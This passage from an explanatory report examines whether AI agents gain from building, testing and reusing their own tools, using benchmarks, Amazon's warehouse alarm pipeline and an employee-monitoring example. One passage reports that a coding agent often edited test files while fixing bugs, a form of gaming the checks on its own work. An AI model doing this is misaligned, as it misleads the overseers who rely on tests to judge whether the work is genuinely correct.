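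HyperTool's blocks and Rai's scripts are throwaway code, so neither test shows what an agent gains by saving tools. A Microsoft study, *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), does show this. In it, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 worked on office tasks from two benchmarks, TheAgentCompany and APEX-Agents. Agents that wrote programs around a fixed set of tools used 15% to 57% fewer tokens than agents that called the same tools directly. Agents with only bash, a general command line, mostly used even fewer tokens and scored higher.

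Mak and colleagues then gave the bash agents a folder that persisted between tasks and encouraged them to build reusable tools. The agents' scores didn't detectably change. Token use fell by 6% in one of the four combinations of model and benchmark and rose by 10% to 30% in the others. Judging by the formula for throwaway code, this was probably because the agents' bash commands were short, so reusable tools could save little work. The median command was two lines long on one benchmark and twelve on the other.

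The software around the model can affect token use more than the interface the model uses to reach its tools. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared agents that used MCP with the same agents using a command line. With MCP, Claude Code used 43% fewer input tokens than it did with the command line, while Codex used sixteen times as many. The study had too few completed runs of each to establish whether MCP itself raises or lowers input token use.

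### Does long input still reduce quality?

Evidence from 2026 suggests that whether models handle a million tokens as well as a thousand depends on what they have to do with the input. If they always did, saving context would save only money and time.

Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) report in *LEAPS* that leading models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 get close to full marks on tests of recalling facts from 512,000 tokens of input. But the models often did no better than a naive baseline when they had to keep track of coins moving between piles or orders in a market. Counting an employee's logons over several months is a similar task. Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code, so the results show how much an agent loses without tools. They didn't test GPT-6 Astra, the model that made Willison optimistic about context rot.

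Models have trouble counting and combining information at shorter lengths too. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) found that GPT-5.4's performance began to decline at about 40,000 tokens, or 4% of a typical context window today, on a benchmark that requires classifying many items and adding up the results.

Other researchers doubt that length itself is the cause. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), which tests reasoning about networks, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% at 200,000 tokens to 60% at 922,000, while GPT-5.6 Luna stayed between 38% and 44%. Neither change was statistically significant. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) studied five small models and found that neutral filler did almost no harm to four of them, but they lost most of their accuracy when a few sentences contradicted the evidence. The amount of attention that stayed on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation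 in accuracy losses, while length explained only 2% to 8%.

If the same holds for large models, they would have trouble finding the relevant entry in an activity log, because logs contain thousands of entries that differ only in a time or a file name. A tool that removes the irrelevant entries would then help even when the whole log fits in the context window.

### What the model no longer sees

These savings come with a loss of information. The model receives only the tool's output, so if two employees' logs produce the same output, the model cannot tell them apart.

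Suppose two employees each log on four times on a Tuesday, and both average four logons a day. One always uses her own computer, while the other uses his own once and the finance director's three times. Each logon record in CERT r4.2 names the computer, but `logon_frequency` doesn't use that field and returns four logons against an average of 4.0 for both employees. Even a more capable model couldn't distinguish them from this output, because it is the same for both.

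The tool builder could add the names of the computers to the result, but the tool might still leave out the time of day or the order in which the employee visited the machines. No short result can contain everything. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 30-token result can carry at most about 500 bits, while marking each of the 32,800 entries as normal or suspicious would take 32,800 bits.

However, tools can return longer results and still save almost as much context. If the logon tool returned 3,000 tokens instead of 30, with a list of computers, the unusual hours and a sample of raw entries, it would still save 99.8% of the tokens needed to read the log. Audit-LLM's one-sentence results are easy to read, but on logs of this size they leave out a lot of information for almost no extra saving. Short results also keep more personal data out of the model's context.

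The loss is also reversible in principle, because the log is still in storage and the model can write another function to check for unfamiliar computers. But the model needs a reason to run that check, and "four logons, average 4.0" doesn't provide one.

### Other ways to handle too much input

With a longer window, no information is lost before the model starts work, but running the model takes more money and time, and quality declines on tasks that involve counting or combining information. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, measured the cost of running three open-weight models on rented hardware. Each generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000. Customers may not notice this difference, since Anthropic announced in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* that it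 charges the same price per token for long and short requests.

Compacting earlier context often works well. In *Less Context, Better Agents* (Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 entered hotel bills into accounting software. It completed 71.0% of the bills with its full history, 79.0% when it kept only the last five tool calls, and 91.6% when it also kept a summary of earlier calls, while using over 60% fewer tokens. In this task the current state of the form matters most, and old versions mainly distract the agent. Belcak and colleagues also found that frequent compaction caused little or no loss of accuracy across a wide range of tasks.

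Compaction is limited because the agent has to decide what to keep before it knows what it will need. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the smallest summary sufficient to answer a given set of questions is as long as the shortest message that would let a receiver answer any of them, when the sender doesn't know which one will be asked. They also tested Anthropic's compaction service on a list of 15,000 items. They told it that later questions would only ask whether a given item was on the list, but its answers were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this kind of question, did far better in the same space.

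A self-built tool has an advantage here because it runs on the original data after the agent has received the question. That advantage is lost if the agent reuses an old tool for a new question. For example, `logon_frequency` reflects a decision made months earlier that only the number of logons matters.

Sub-agents divide the reading among several contexts. For one employee in CERT r4.2, a separate sub-agent could read each of the 18 months, about 91,000 tokens per month, and report to a main agent. A sub-agent sees the raw entries, so it might notice the finance director's computer without being told to look for it. But the sub-agents together still read all 1.6 million tokens, and they could miss a theft spread over several months.

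*Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off by comparing agents that loaded a skill's instructions into their own context with agents that passed the job to a sub-agent. For the stronger models, sub-agents reduced the largest context on over 80% of tasks, but total token use rose substantially. Sub-agents were more accurate only when the skill clearly stated its inputs and outputs. With ordinary skills written by people, loading the instructions directly worked as well or better.

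Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) combine code with sub-agents in *Recursive Language Models*. They store the entire prompt as a variable in a Python session. The main model receives only basic facts about the prompt, such as its length and opening lines, and writes code to search it or cut it into pieces. The code can also call another model on any piece, in a loop if necessary, and save the answers in variables. The main model then receives a shortened version of whatever the code prints and decides what to do next.

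They tested the method with GPT-5, which had a context window of 272,000 tokens. In the table, document search means answering questions from 1,000 documents, labelling means classifying nearly every item in a list and combining the results, and pairs means doing the same for nearly every pair of items. The scores are percentages.

| Method | Document search (6–11 million tokens) | Labelling (131,000 tokens) | Pairs (32,000 tokens) |
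|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt in context | did not fit | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Stored prompt, code only | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Stored prompt, code and sub-calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

Compaction failed completely on the pairs task, where almost any item may matter later. Code alone did well at searching documents but did worse than plain reading at labelling, because code can't easily determine what a sentence means. The coding agent OpenCode, with the prompt in a file, scored 94.0 on document search, so the full method isn't always necessary, but it scored only 4.8 on pairs.

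A Recursive Language Model can also miss the unfamiliar computer if its code never reads that field. But the model writes the code for the question at hand, and can print a few raw entries and change its approach if something looks odd. The code is not kept for reuse, so it appears in the transcript each time, but the model also has to work out the procedure again.

*Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) confirms the division between the two kinds of task. After training on short inputs, agents that only wrote code could handle much longer ones when a program could solve the whole problem. They struggled when each item required judgement, and agents that called a model on each piece did best on those tasks. For example, code alone can count logons, but a model has to read an email to decide whether it suggests that its author plans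 to take customers to a competitor.

A self-built tool could also contain such calls to a model. Its results would then depend on that model's judgement as well as the code, and the same version of the tool might return different answers about the same employee on different days.

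## Testing, versioning and repairing tools in a working system

In July 2026, engineers at Amazon described an agent that uses self-built tools in daily operation. It handles alarms at the outbound docks of a fulfilment centre, where packed orders leave the warehouse. For each alarm, the agent must identify the problem, find its cause and choose an action, such as moving workers away from a lightly loaded belt. It follows a written procedure with 44 decision steps. A typical step involves fetching measurements, computing a figure and comparing it with a threshold.

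The underlying framework comes from *Eluna* (Liu, Sreekar and colleagues, 2026). A main agent works through the procedure and hands each step to a sub-agent, which gets a fresh context, a Python session and access to live data through MCP. The sub-agent writes code to fetch and analyse the data, and returns only its conclusion to the main agent. This throwaway code already kept most of the raw data out of the model's context, but the sub-agents wrote nearly the same code again for every alarm. Rewriting it took time, and differences in the code between runs could lead to different verdicts on the same situation.

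Microsoft had a similar problem with the guides its staff follow when an online service fails. In *StepFly* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025), database queries that the model wrote on the spot were a main source of error. The model rewrote templates it should have copied, left out conditions or got the syntax wrong. StepFly turns each template into a small function in advance, so the agent only supplies the parameters.

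Before deployment, Amazon's engineers had a model write a tool for each recurring step. During an alarm, the agent calls these tools and writes its own code only when it has to.

### From a written step to a tested tool

The pipeline needs labelled cases, which pair the data from some past moment with the correct verdict for a step. To produce them, experts explained how to judge each step, and the engineers wrote a program that applied this logic to historical data. The pipeline's achievement is smaller than it first appears, because people had already written the logic in code. They couldn't deploy that program, though, because it reads complete historical snapshots, whereas live data arrives in other formats and sometimes has gaps. The engineers expect the pipeline's advantage over hand-written tools to come more from maintenance, when the data sources change, than from the first version.

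Tool building starts when a data-collecting agent carries out the written step on three labelled cases. The system records the agent's code, the format of the data it received (column names, data types, number of rows) and whether its verdict matched the label. The tool builder, which Amazon calls the tool maker, reads this trace and the written step, then writes a candidate function. The system runs the candidate on labelled cases. If it gets some wrong, a model acting as reflector writes a short diagnosis and the tool maker revises the code, for up to three rounds. In the final admission step, people decide whether to promote the tool into production.

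These tests compare the output with a known answer, like CRAFT's checks but unlike Audit-LLM's trial calls. The trace also helps prevent mistakes like the swapped day and month in the logon example, because the tool maker sees more of the real data before writing anything.

The finished tools return a verdict with the measured value, the threshold and an explanation. They take the threshold from a central store of settings for each site. If `flag_bulk_transfers` worked this way, its ten-megabyte limit would appear in the transcript of every investigation and take up only a few tokens.

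### What each part of the pipeline contributes

The engineers tested the pipeline by having four models generate the tools, usually 30 times, with and without the trace and the repair rounds. The table gives the percentage of tools that passed every held-out test case, meaning every case the pipeline had not used to build them.

| Tool maker | Written procedure only | With data trace | With repair | With both |
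|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 75.7 | 84.9 | 89.3 | 94.5 |
| GLM-5 | 76.8 | 83.4 | 88.0 | 93.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 74.2 | 71.6 | 79.9 | 81.1 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 56.4 | 60.4 | 58.7 | 65.8 |

When GLM-4.7 wrote tools from the procedure alone, almost a quarter of them had at least one error. The trace and the repair rounds each removed many of these failures, and together they removed more than three quarters. For this model, more repair couldn't replace the trace. When the engineers let it explore three repairs per round without the trace, it used about 980,000 tokens and got only 87.0% of the tools right.

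The trace was less useful to Qwen3 235B, which drew false conclusions from it about column types and which data source to use. As a result, some of its tools crashed on cases that the versions written without the trace had handled correctly. As in the earlier experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-5-Nano, the quality of the tools depended heavily on the model that wrote them.

The trace also helped the tool maker correct some mistakes of logic. One step should be true when there are no violations, but models kept requiring the count to be above zero. When the data-collecting agent made the same mistake on a labelled case, the trace showed that its verdict was wrong, and the tool maker dropped the requirement. Other candidates rounded a figure before comparing it with the threshold, which can change the verdict in close cases. The data-collecting agent's code didn't round, so the tool maker had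 a correct example to follow.

Reflection worked faster when the model had this evidence. In tests with Claude Opus and three rounds of repair, asking for a diagnosis raised the pass rate from 92.8% to 94.5% with the trace, but lowered it from 91.6% to 90.5% without it. The model apparently spent its early repair rounds on wrong explanations when it couldn't see the real data. Given ten rounds, reflection without the trace reached 94.3%, while repair without a diagnosis levelled off at about 92.5%.

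Repair can also make a tool worse. One step checks whether a collector belt is empty enough to move workers elsewhere. For each quadrant, the procedure requires the average over the five minutes up to the latest reading, excluding anything older than ten minutes. The first candidate was almost correct, but it left out readings exactly five minutes old and failed six tests. Two rounds later, the tool maker had replaced the five-minute average with one over the whole ten minutes. The new version failed fewer tests, even though it followed the procedure less closely. A competent programmer would have kept the first version and changed `>` to `>=`.

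Models make similar mistakes when they repair ordinary software. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, had three models repair 832 known bugs and examined 812 of the repairs by hand. They found 72.7% of these faulty, including some that passed every available test. This is a good reason for a person to read a repaired tool, as well as check its test results, before admitting it.

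### Clarifying the procedure

With Claude Opus as the tool maker, the full pipeline also reached 94.5%. Adding test data raised this to about 96.6%, and then clarifying the written procedure raised it to 99.9%. So most of the remaining failures came from gaps in the instructions and tests, which even a better programmer could only have filled by guessing.

Extra data helps when two readings of a rule agree on every existing case. If the load on a belt is steady, its five-minute and ten-minute averages are the same, so tests on that data can't distinguish the two versions of the tool. Adding a case in which the load changed six minutes ago makes their results differ. But a failed test only shows that the tool maker's reading is wrong, and there may be several others to try. With a clearer sentence in the procedure, the tool maker can see which one the author meant.

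A clear procedure can make up for missing labels. The engineers also tried the pipeline without labelled cases, using models to screen the traces and a vote among ten candidate tools to choose the right answers. GLM-4.7 reached 91.6% this way. With the clarified procedure, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 99.1%, though the change of model may explain some of that gain. The engineers presumably clarified the steps they had seen fail, so the 99.9% may not hold for an unfamiliar procedure, which would have ambiguities that nobody had found yet.

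Ambiguous instructions are common. Mao and colleagues examined 92 of Microsoft's troubleshooting guides and found that unclear or imprecise wording made up 37.4% of the problems. Often the guide didn't describe the action, or gave a condition that nobody could measure. They concluded that most of the guides were not ready for automation. StepFly later succeeded on about 94% of its test incidents with GPT-4.1, but experienced staff had first revised the 15 guides it used.

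In the insider-theft example, an instruction to look for "unusual" transfers has the same defect. A model that turns it into code has to choose a threshold, and ten megabytes is as good a guess as many others. The company could avoid the guess by defining "unusual" before a model writes the tool.

### Speed, errors and tokens

In production, the tools cut the median time to handle an alarm by 42%. Because each tool returns a short, structured verdict, the main agent can also call it directly, without a sub-agent to write code and interpret the data. In a controlled test, this simpler design reduced median latency by a further 62%. Amazon published only relative figures, for competitive reasons.

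The engineers had trained two fairly small models for the task, and they tested each one three times on 1,500 historical alarms. An answer counted as correct only if the whole diagnosis was right. The error rate fell from 2.8% to 1.8% with Qwen3 32B and from 1.7% to 0.8% with GLM-4.5-Air. Both differences were statistically significant.

The engineers trained separate versions of each model to work with and without the tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. But the versions without tools probably didn't make more errors for lack of training, since they went through their training data twice and the others only once. The more likely explanation is that a fixed function applies a rule the same way every time. Held-out tests are very important because the function will be just as consistent if the rule is wrong.

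Total output per alarm fell from 14,998 tokens to 6,225 with Qwen3 32B. Most of the saving was in code written by sub-agents, which dropped from 7,452 tokens to 1,466. Much of the remaining code was tool calls. The sub-agents' reasoning also halved, since choosing a tool takes less thought than planning a program.

These figures can go into the break-even formula for throwaway code, which divides the tokens spent on building by the tokens saved per use. GLM-4.7 used about 800,000 tokens to build the tool library. The agent then saves 8,773 tokens per alarm:

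```
K = 799,000 / (14,998 − 6,225) ≈ 91 alarms
```

This estimate is rough because the 799,000 tokens are GLM-4.7's total for generating and repairing the tools, while the saving includes only output tokens from the much smaller Qwen3 32B, which have a different price. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool maker, the same pass rate took 395,000 tokens, which would lower the break-even point to 45 alarms, although each of its tokens may well cost more.

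Other researchers have found break-even points of the same order or lower. In *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), generated code for simple function-calling tasks took only 9,600 tokens to write and broke even after about 17 uses. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) reports break-even points of 31, 41 and 50 uses for workflows that handle requests about songs, alarms and artists. Each workflow had only 24 to 27 different requests to handle, so none would have broken even if each request had come up only once.

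Such figures leave out some of the work of building and maintaining tools. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026) gives break-even points of 1.4 to 15.5 uses for programs that operate a computer, but notes that they exclude earlier failed attempts, extra runs to collect traces and replacements when the environment changes. With DeepSeek as the model, failed attempts used a median of 1.7 million tokens, compared with 259,000 for successful ones. Amazon's figure likewise excludes the work of labelling cases and reviewing tools.

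Even if the break-even point were several times higher, a busy warehouse would reach it without much difficulty. Liu and colleagues report that a related agent, which diagnoses faults on robotic conveyors, had processed roughly 8,000 triggers at one site.

### Fixed versions and three upstream faults

Every call to one of Amazon's tools logs the tool's version, inputs and outputs. A separate monitoring agent reviews these logs in batches and looks for patterns that no single alarm would show. If it flags a tool, the pipeline generates and tests a new version, which replaces the old one after passing the held-out cases and a manual review. The agent that calls the tools doesn't depend on any particular version, so the engineers can install or withdraw a version by changing a setting, without retraining the model. They reported that they had not yet needed to withdraw a version.

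The fixed versions exposed three faults in the data that the tools received:

1. One field had a different data type in production than in the offline data. The agent's freshly written code had silently adapted to whichever type it found. The fixed tool stopped with the same error every time, which led the engineers to the field.
2. One data source reported the cumulative number of events, while the procedure referred to events that were currently active. The tool passed its offline tests. In production, the monitoring agent noticed that the step came out positive suspiciously often.
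3. One data source switched from percentages to decimals without notice, so that 75 became 0.75. The monitoring agent noticed the shift in the logged values.

In the first case, the throwaway code arguably handled the alarm better, since it kept working while the tool crashed. But it hid the fault. Each sub-agent had to deal with the mismatch on its own, and nothing guaranteed that they would all do so correctly. The crash was inconvenient once, but it revealed the fault so that somebody could fix the cause.

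The third fault was more dangerous because the code could keep running. Suppose a step checks whether a belt is more than 60% full. After the change, a belt that is 75% full reads as 0.75, so the tool treats it as nearly empty. The tool would make this mistake on every call until someone intervened. A model writing fresh code might or might not notice the odd values, so its results would vary for reasons that are hard to reconstruct. The saved tool's errors would all underestimate how full the belt is, and its log would show when they began.

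None of these faults was in the tool maker's programming. The second fault shows why a test suite built from historical data can't be the only check on a tool, since the tests may contain a false assumption about what a number means. Liu and colleagues likewise attribute the conveyor agent's remaining errors to gaps in the written procedure and to poor upstream data. But their team overlaps with the dock agent's team, so this is not independent confirmation.

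Stored tools and skills can go out of date even if nobody edits them. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that extracts a skill's assumptions about its environment, such as a service address, a package version or a data format, and checks whether they still hold. A model repaired 10% of cases in one round when it was told only that a skill was stale, and 78% when it was also told which assumption had failed. The success check was fairly lenient, since for simple substitutions it only required the new value to appear in place of the old one. Still, the difference is large, and it suggests that the error message from Amazon's first fault was useful for repair as well as detection.

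The main benefit of versioning for oversight is that someone can find which code produced a past verdict and rerun it. If a tool's threshold is wrong, engineers can search the log for every alarm it affected. Neither is possible if an agent overwrites a tool under the same name. A full audit record also has to include what the tool read while running.

### Limits of the Amazon evidence

All of these results come from one application, and the people who built the system also evaluated it. The engineers say they haven't shown whether the method works for less structured instructions, and they can't guarantee that the automated checks would catch every failure without human review. Humans controlled the procedure, the labels and the decision to promote a tool, so the deployment provides little evidence about agents that approve their own tools.

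A security team investigating employees would find it harder to copy the method. The warehouse engineers could check whether a belt was full at a given time and label thousands of such moments with a program, but a company rarely knows which former employees stole data without getting caught. It could stage thefts to create test cases, as Song and colleagues did on their 21 machines, but those would test the tools only against methods of theft that somebody had already thought of.

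The monitoring would also be less effective. Amazon's second fault was noticeable because a step returned positive results far too often. A tool that misses thefts returns a long series of empty results, but so does a correct tool at a company where almost nobody steals. The log of `flag_bulk_transfers` would look normal while the function skipped every file under ten megabytes.

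## Whether agents reuse the tools they build

Amazon's dock agent follows the same written steps for alarm after alarm, so the engineers knew it would call their tools again. Most agents that save their own tools have to guess which ones they will need later. An agent that guesses wrong uses tokens to build a tool that doesn't save any in later tasks.

How often agents reuse their tools depends heavily on what counts as reuse. Some researchers count a script that runs twice in one task. Others count it only if it runs again in a later task, or if its text reappears word for word in a second solution.

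### Early libraries for mathematics

*Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) reports the best-known sceptical result. It examines two systems whose makers had reported higher accuracy from building a library. LEGO-Prover writes proofs that a computer can check and stores lemmas, small proved results that might help with later proofs. TroVE writes Python programs to answer maths questions and keeps general functions for later questions.

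LEGO-Prover learned over 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 of them were in the model's input when it solved a problem. Exactly one was reused, meaning that it appeared verbatim in the solutions to two different problems. Matching lemmas by name alone, which allows for small edits, raised the total to six.

For TroVE, a function counted as reused if it contributed to a correct answer after the system had saved it. Over 3,201 questions, TroVE's libraries ended up with 15 functions, and two of them met this test. A function that checks for perfect squares helped once, and one that checks for primes helped twice.

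TroVE's improvement over simpler methods probably came from making many attempts and taking a vote. It writes 15 candidate programs for each question, five of them with the library, and chooses the most common answer. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues kept the 15 candidates but removed the library, accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, significantly so in two. They also gave LEGO-Prover a separate library for each problem, so that it couldn't carry anything over. This version solved one problem fewer than the full system, although they could only afford to test it on 12 problems.

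The LEGO-Prover paper had argued that a lemma can help as an example for the model to adapt, even if the model never copies it. A follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), tested this "soft reuse" by measuring how much of a lemma would have to change to appear in a proof, and comparing lemmas the model had seen with similar ones it hadn't. The lemmas it had seen were closer to the finished proof, so the model did draw on them. But this difference disappeared when the paper looked for lemmas that resembled parts of two different proofs, which means each lemma was too specific to help with more than one problem.

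The follow-up also found that the library's apparent benefit came from extra computation. Each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computation as an attempt by a simpler method without a library. With GPT-4o on a fifth of the test problems, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% and the simpler method 23.1% when both had the same number of attempts. When LEGO-Prover had only as much computation as the simpler method, it solved 23.8%, which is no real difference.

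These experiments used models that are now old, and TroVE ran on an especially small one. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also suspect that TroVE's questions were too varied for reuse, since Python's standard libraries already cover most of what the questions have in common. If they are right, the result is weaker evidence against self-built tools in general, because an agent can't get much out of a library when its tasks have little in common.

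### What newer agents do with their tools

Current models write scripts readily. *CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that operates a computer through terminal commands and can save files as it works. In 105 long desktop tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol created 776 executable files and ran 192 of them (24.7%) in at least two separate commands.

This is a loose definition of reuse, because a script that crashes, is fixed and runs again would presumably count. It also covers only reuse within a task, so it doesn't show whether any of the files would have helped in later tasks. Some were clearly worthwhile even if they ran only once. In one task, the agent had to find medical records among the files on a desktop, and it wrote a tool that combined all the images into one picture so it could view them all at once.

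In the Microsoft study of office tasks, Mak and colleagues gave agents a folder that persisted between tasks. They used a stricter definition of reuse, counting a tool only if the agent had created and run it in an earlier task. They also compared the success rates of calls to reused tools and freshly written commands.

| Benchmark and model | Tools created | Run at least once | Reused in a later task | Success rate, reused tools | Success rate, fresh commands |
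|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Claude Opus 4.8 | 21 | 19 | 12 | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 83.7% | 88.3% |
| APEX-Agents, Claude Opus 4.8 | 32 | 29 | 14 | 96.4% | 96.1% |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80.1% | 86.2% |

The agents reused 42 of their 75 tools, a far higher share than in the mathematical systems. One script for extracting text from documents ran 254 times. But reuse didn't make the agents noticeably better. On TheAgentCompany, the two models scored an average of 1.6 points lower than with plain shell commands (95% confidence interval, 3.6 points lower to 0.3 higher). On APEX-Agents, the difference was 0.2 points. GPT-5.5 reused all its tools there and scored 45.9% instead of 44.6%, well within the margin of error.

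The success rates may explain this. Opus 4.8's fresh commands already worked about 95% of the time, so a saved tool could be only slightly more reliable. GPT-5.5's saved tools failed more often than its fresh commands, and on APEX-Agents this was largely because it more often called them with arguments they rejected. A model that writes a new script doesn't have to remember what arguments an old one takes.

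Agents may also build tools suited to building tools. In *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026), agents rewrote their own code over ten generations, guided only by records of earlier rewriting. The finished agents worked on 269 programming and terminal tasks. A tool counted as used in a task if the agent called it at least once, even if the call failed.

The agents used a tool for replacing an exact piece of text in 71% to 79% of tasks. They used a tool for viewing a range of lines in about 40% of tasks with GPT and 34% with DeepSeek, and a tool for searching text in only 9% with GPT and 24% with DeepSeek. The original agent could replace only whole files, so the replacement tool added an ability it clearly lacked. But it could already search text with shell commands such as `grep`, which are not included in the search tool figures.

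The GPT agents also built a tool for reading the records of their own rewriting, and improved it in each of the last three generations. They never used it in the 269 tasks, because the tasks didn't involve the work they had built it for.

An improvement loop that can choose what to change may write few or no tools. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model studies an agent's failed attempts to fix software bugs and then edits the agent's prompt, memory, tools or automatic reminders. Over three rounds, the loop "essentially never writes tools" and mostly adds rules of conduct, such as leaving test files alone and checking that a program compiles. In 81% of the test problems on which the agent improved, its original version had edited a test file. Such edits can cause the grading software to reject even a correct fix, and preventing them required no new tool.

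To test whether the loop was missing something, Yang and colleagues gave it a ready-made tool for finding duplicated code, on C++ tasks where the tool seemed useful. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the improved agent solved 22.2% of held-out problems without the tool and 9.3% with it. They attribute the drop to the steps the agent spent on the tool and the rounds the loop spent integrating it.

This is weak evidence against tools in general. It involves a single tool, model and language, and the percentages would fit as few as 54 attempts, in which case the gap is only seven attempts. The researchers supplied the tool, so nobody counted reuse. The loop also received a list of suggested fixes for common failures, and none of them was to write a tool. Still, the result shows that an extra tool can do harm even when it looks relevant.

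### Writing a skill before or after trying the task

Some of the clearest evidence on quality comes from skills, which are stored folders of instructions and scripts. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks from fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science. In one condition, the agents had skills written by people from existing expertise. In another, each agent wrote its own skills and then attempted the task with only those. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed. The self-written column is calculated from the reported differences.

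| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Self-written skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while human-curated ones raised it by 18.2 to 24.8. An earlier version of the paper reported a drop of only 1.3 points from self-written skills, so the size of the harm is rather uncertain.

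In this test, the agent writes a skill for one task and uses it on that same task. The test therefore measures whether a model can write down a useful procedure before trying the work, not whether it reuses the skill in later tasks. Li and colleagues examined the attempts and found three causes of the poor results: the agent sometimes never found the skill it had written, writing the skill took effort away from the task, and some skills contained mistakes stated with confidence. A better set-up could fix the first two problems, but an agent can't easily detect the third without something to check the skill against.

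The benefit of the human-curated skills is probably somewhat exaggerated, because reviewers rejected proposed tasks if skills made no measurable difference to the results. Even so, agents did worse with the skills on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because a skill prescribed a needlessly complicated method. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, while those with four or more gained only 10, so a larger collection can evidently be less useful than a small one, even when people wrote all of it.

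Models can write much better skills if they get to practise. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a skill that identifies the task but contains no advice on it. An agent attempts practice tasks with the skill, and a model examines what went wrong, writes one or two revisions and tests them. A separate reviewer, who sees the evidence but not the model's reasoning, rejects any revision that changes nothing important, that the agent never loads, or that is unusable. The process can try up to four revisions per skill. The instructions for this process are also a skill, which the system improves beforehand in the same way.

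On 83 SkillsBench tasks, GPT-6 Luna had a pass rate of 60.7% with the resulting skills and 56.4% with the human-curated ones. Without the improvements to the system's own instructions, the pass rate was 55.9%, so practice and revision still roughly matched the human-curated skills.

The comparison is a little unfair to the human authors, who wrote their skills independently of the benchmark, while the system had graded attempts to learn from. A person who could watch an agent fail and revise the skill four times would probably do better too. But for a company deciding whether to let an agent write its own skills, the more useful finding is that a language model can write good skills after practice, even though those it writes without practice can be harmful.

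### When saving a tool is worthwhile

These results look contradictory mainly because a saved tool is worth reusing only under two conditions. The agent must need it again, and calling it must work better or use fewer resources than writing new code. Repetitive work meets the first condition, and testing tools and revising them after failures help meet the second.

LEGO-Prover shows that quality alone doesn't make a tool reusable. A proof checker had verified the lemmas in its library, so they were as reliable as any tool could be, but hardly any fitted a second problem. On APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 needed all ten of its tools again, but they were no more reliable than fresh code. Skill∞ had practice tasks, grades and several chances to revise, and Amazon's pipeline had labelled cases, repair rounds and a procedure that repeats for every alarm.

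Earlier successes fit this explanation too. Voyager's Minecraft agent needed the same basic skills in every new world, and the game showed whether each one had worked. Qian and colleagues gained from reuse because they chose questions that shared a method and passed on only correct tools. In Audit-LLM, removing the tools lowered accuracy by nine points, but this shows that running code on the logs helps, and throwaway code could also provide that benefit.

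None of these studies varied repetition, testing and revision separately, so the explanation is partly hindsight. It's also unclear how much the office agents would have gained from testing. Calls to Opus 4.8's saved tools rarely failed outright, so tests could have prevented few such failures. Calls to GPT-5.5's saved tools failed 16% to 20% of the time, and better testing might have prevented some of those failures.

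For the company investigating its employees, whether a tool saves tokens overall depends on how the company uses the agent. In the earlier example, a tool that replaced a 400-token script had to be used 77 times to save as many tokens as it took to build. If the company investigates two people a year and calls the tool once for each, that will take about 38 years. If it checks a thousand employees every night, the tool will save that many tokens on the first night.

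The tools that get reused also have to save enough to offset the ones that don't. In Opus 4.8's library on TheAgentCompany, 12 of 21 tools ran in later tasks, seven ran only in the task that produced them and two never ran. If a library of such tools had the same pattern, each of the 12 reused tools would need about 134 uses, instead of 77, for the library to break even.

### Unused tools still need review

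A tool that no later task needs saves no more context, but it stays in the library as code that someone has to review. In the office experiments, 33 of the 75 tools never ran in a later task. If the tools were equally long, a reviewer who read each one at admission would spend 44% of the reading time on tools that were never reused. The reviewer couldn't skip them, because nobody knows in advance which tools will be reused.

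The company could reduce this work by waiting to add new tools to its library. The agent could keep each new script in a temporary folder that later tasks can't call from. If a later task needs the same function, a person or a set of tests would check the script before it enters the library. This would slow the first reuse, but reviewers would concentrate on tools that more than one task needs. The company could also remove tools that no task has called for several months.

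The company must keep the record of a tool after withdrawing it. A script that ran only once may have produced the result that got an employee fired, and the court's expert will need the exact version. The company should therefore archive every script that ran on the logs, including throwaway ones, and keep only the useful scripts in the active library. Storing the scripts costs little, and nobody has to review an archived script unless a question comes up about it.

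Counting tools by name can also underestimate how much code there is to review. Mak and colleagues counted a script once even if the agent later overwrote it. That is reasonable for measuring reuse, but a reviewer has to treat each rewritten version as new code, because it may read different data or return a different answer.

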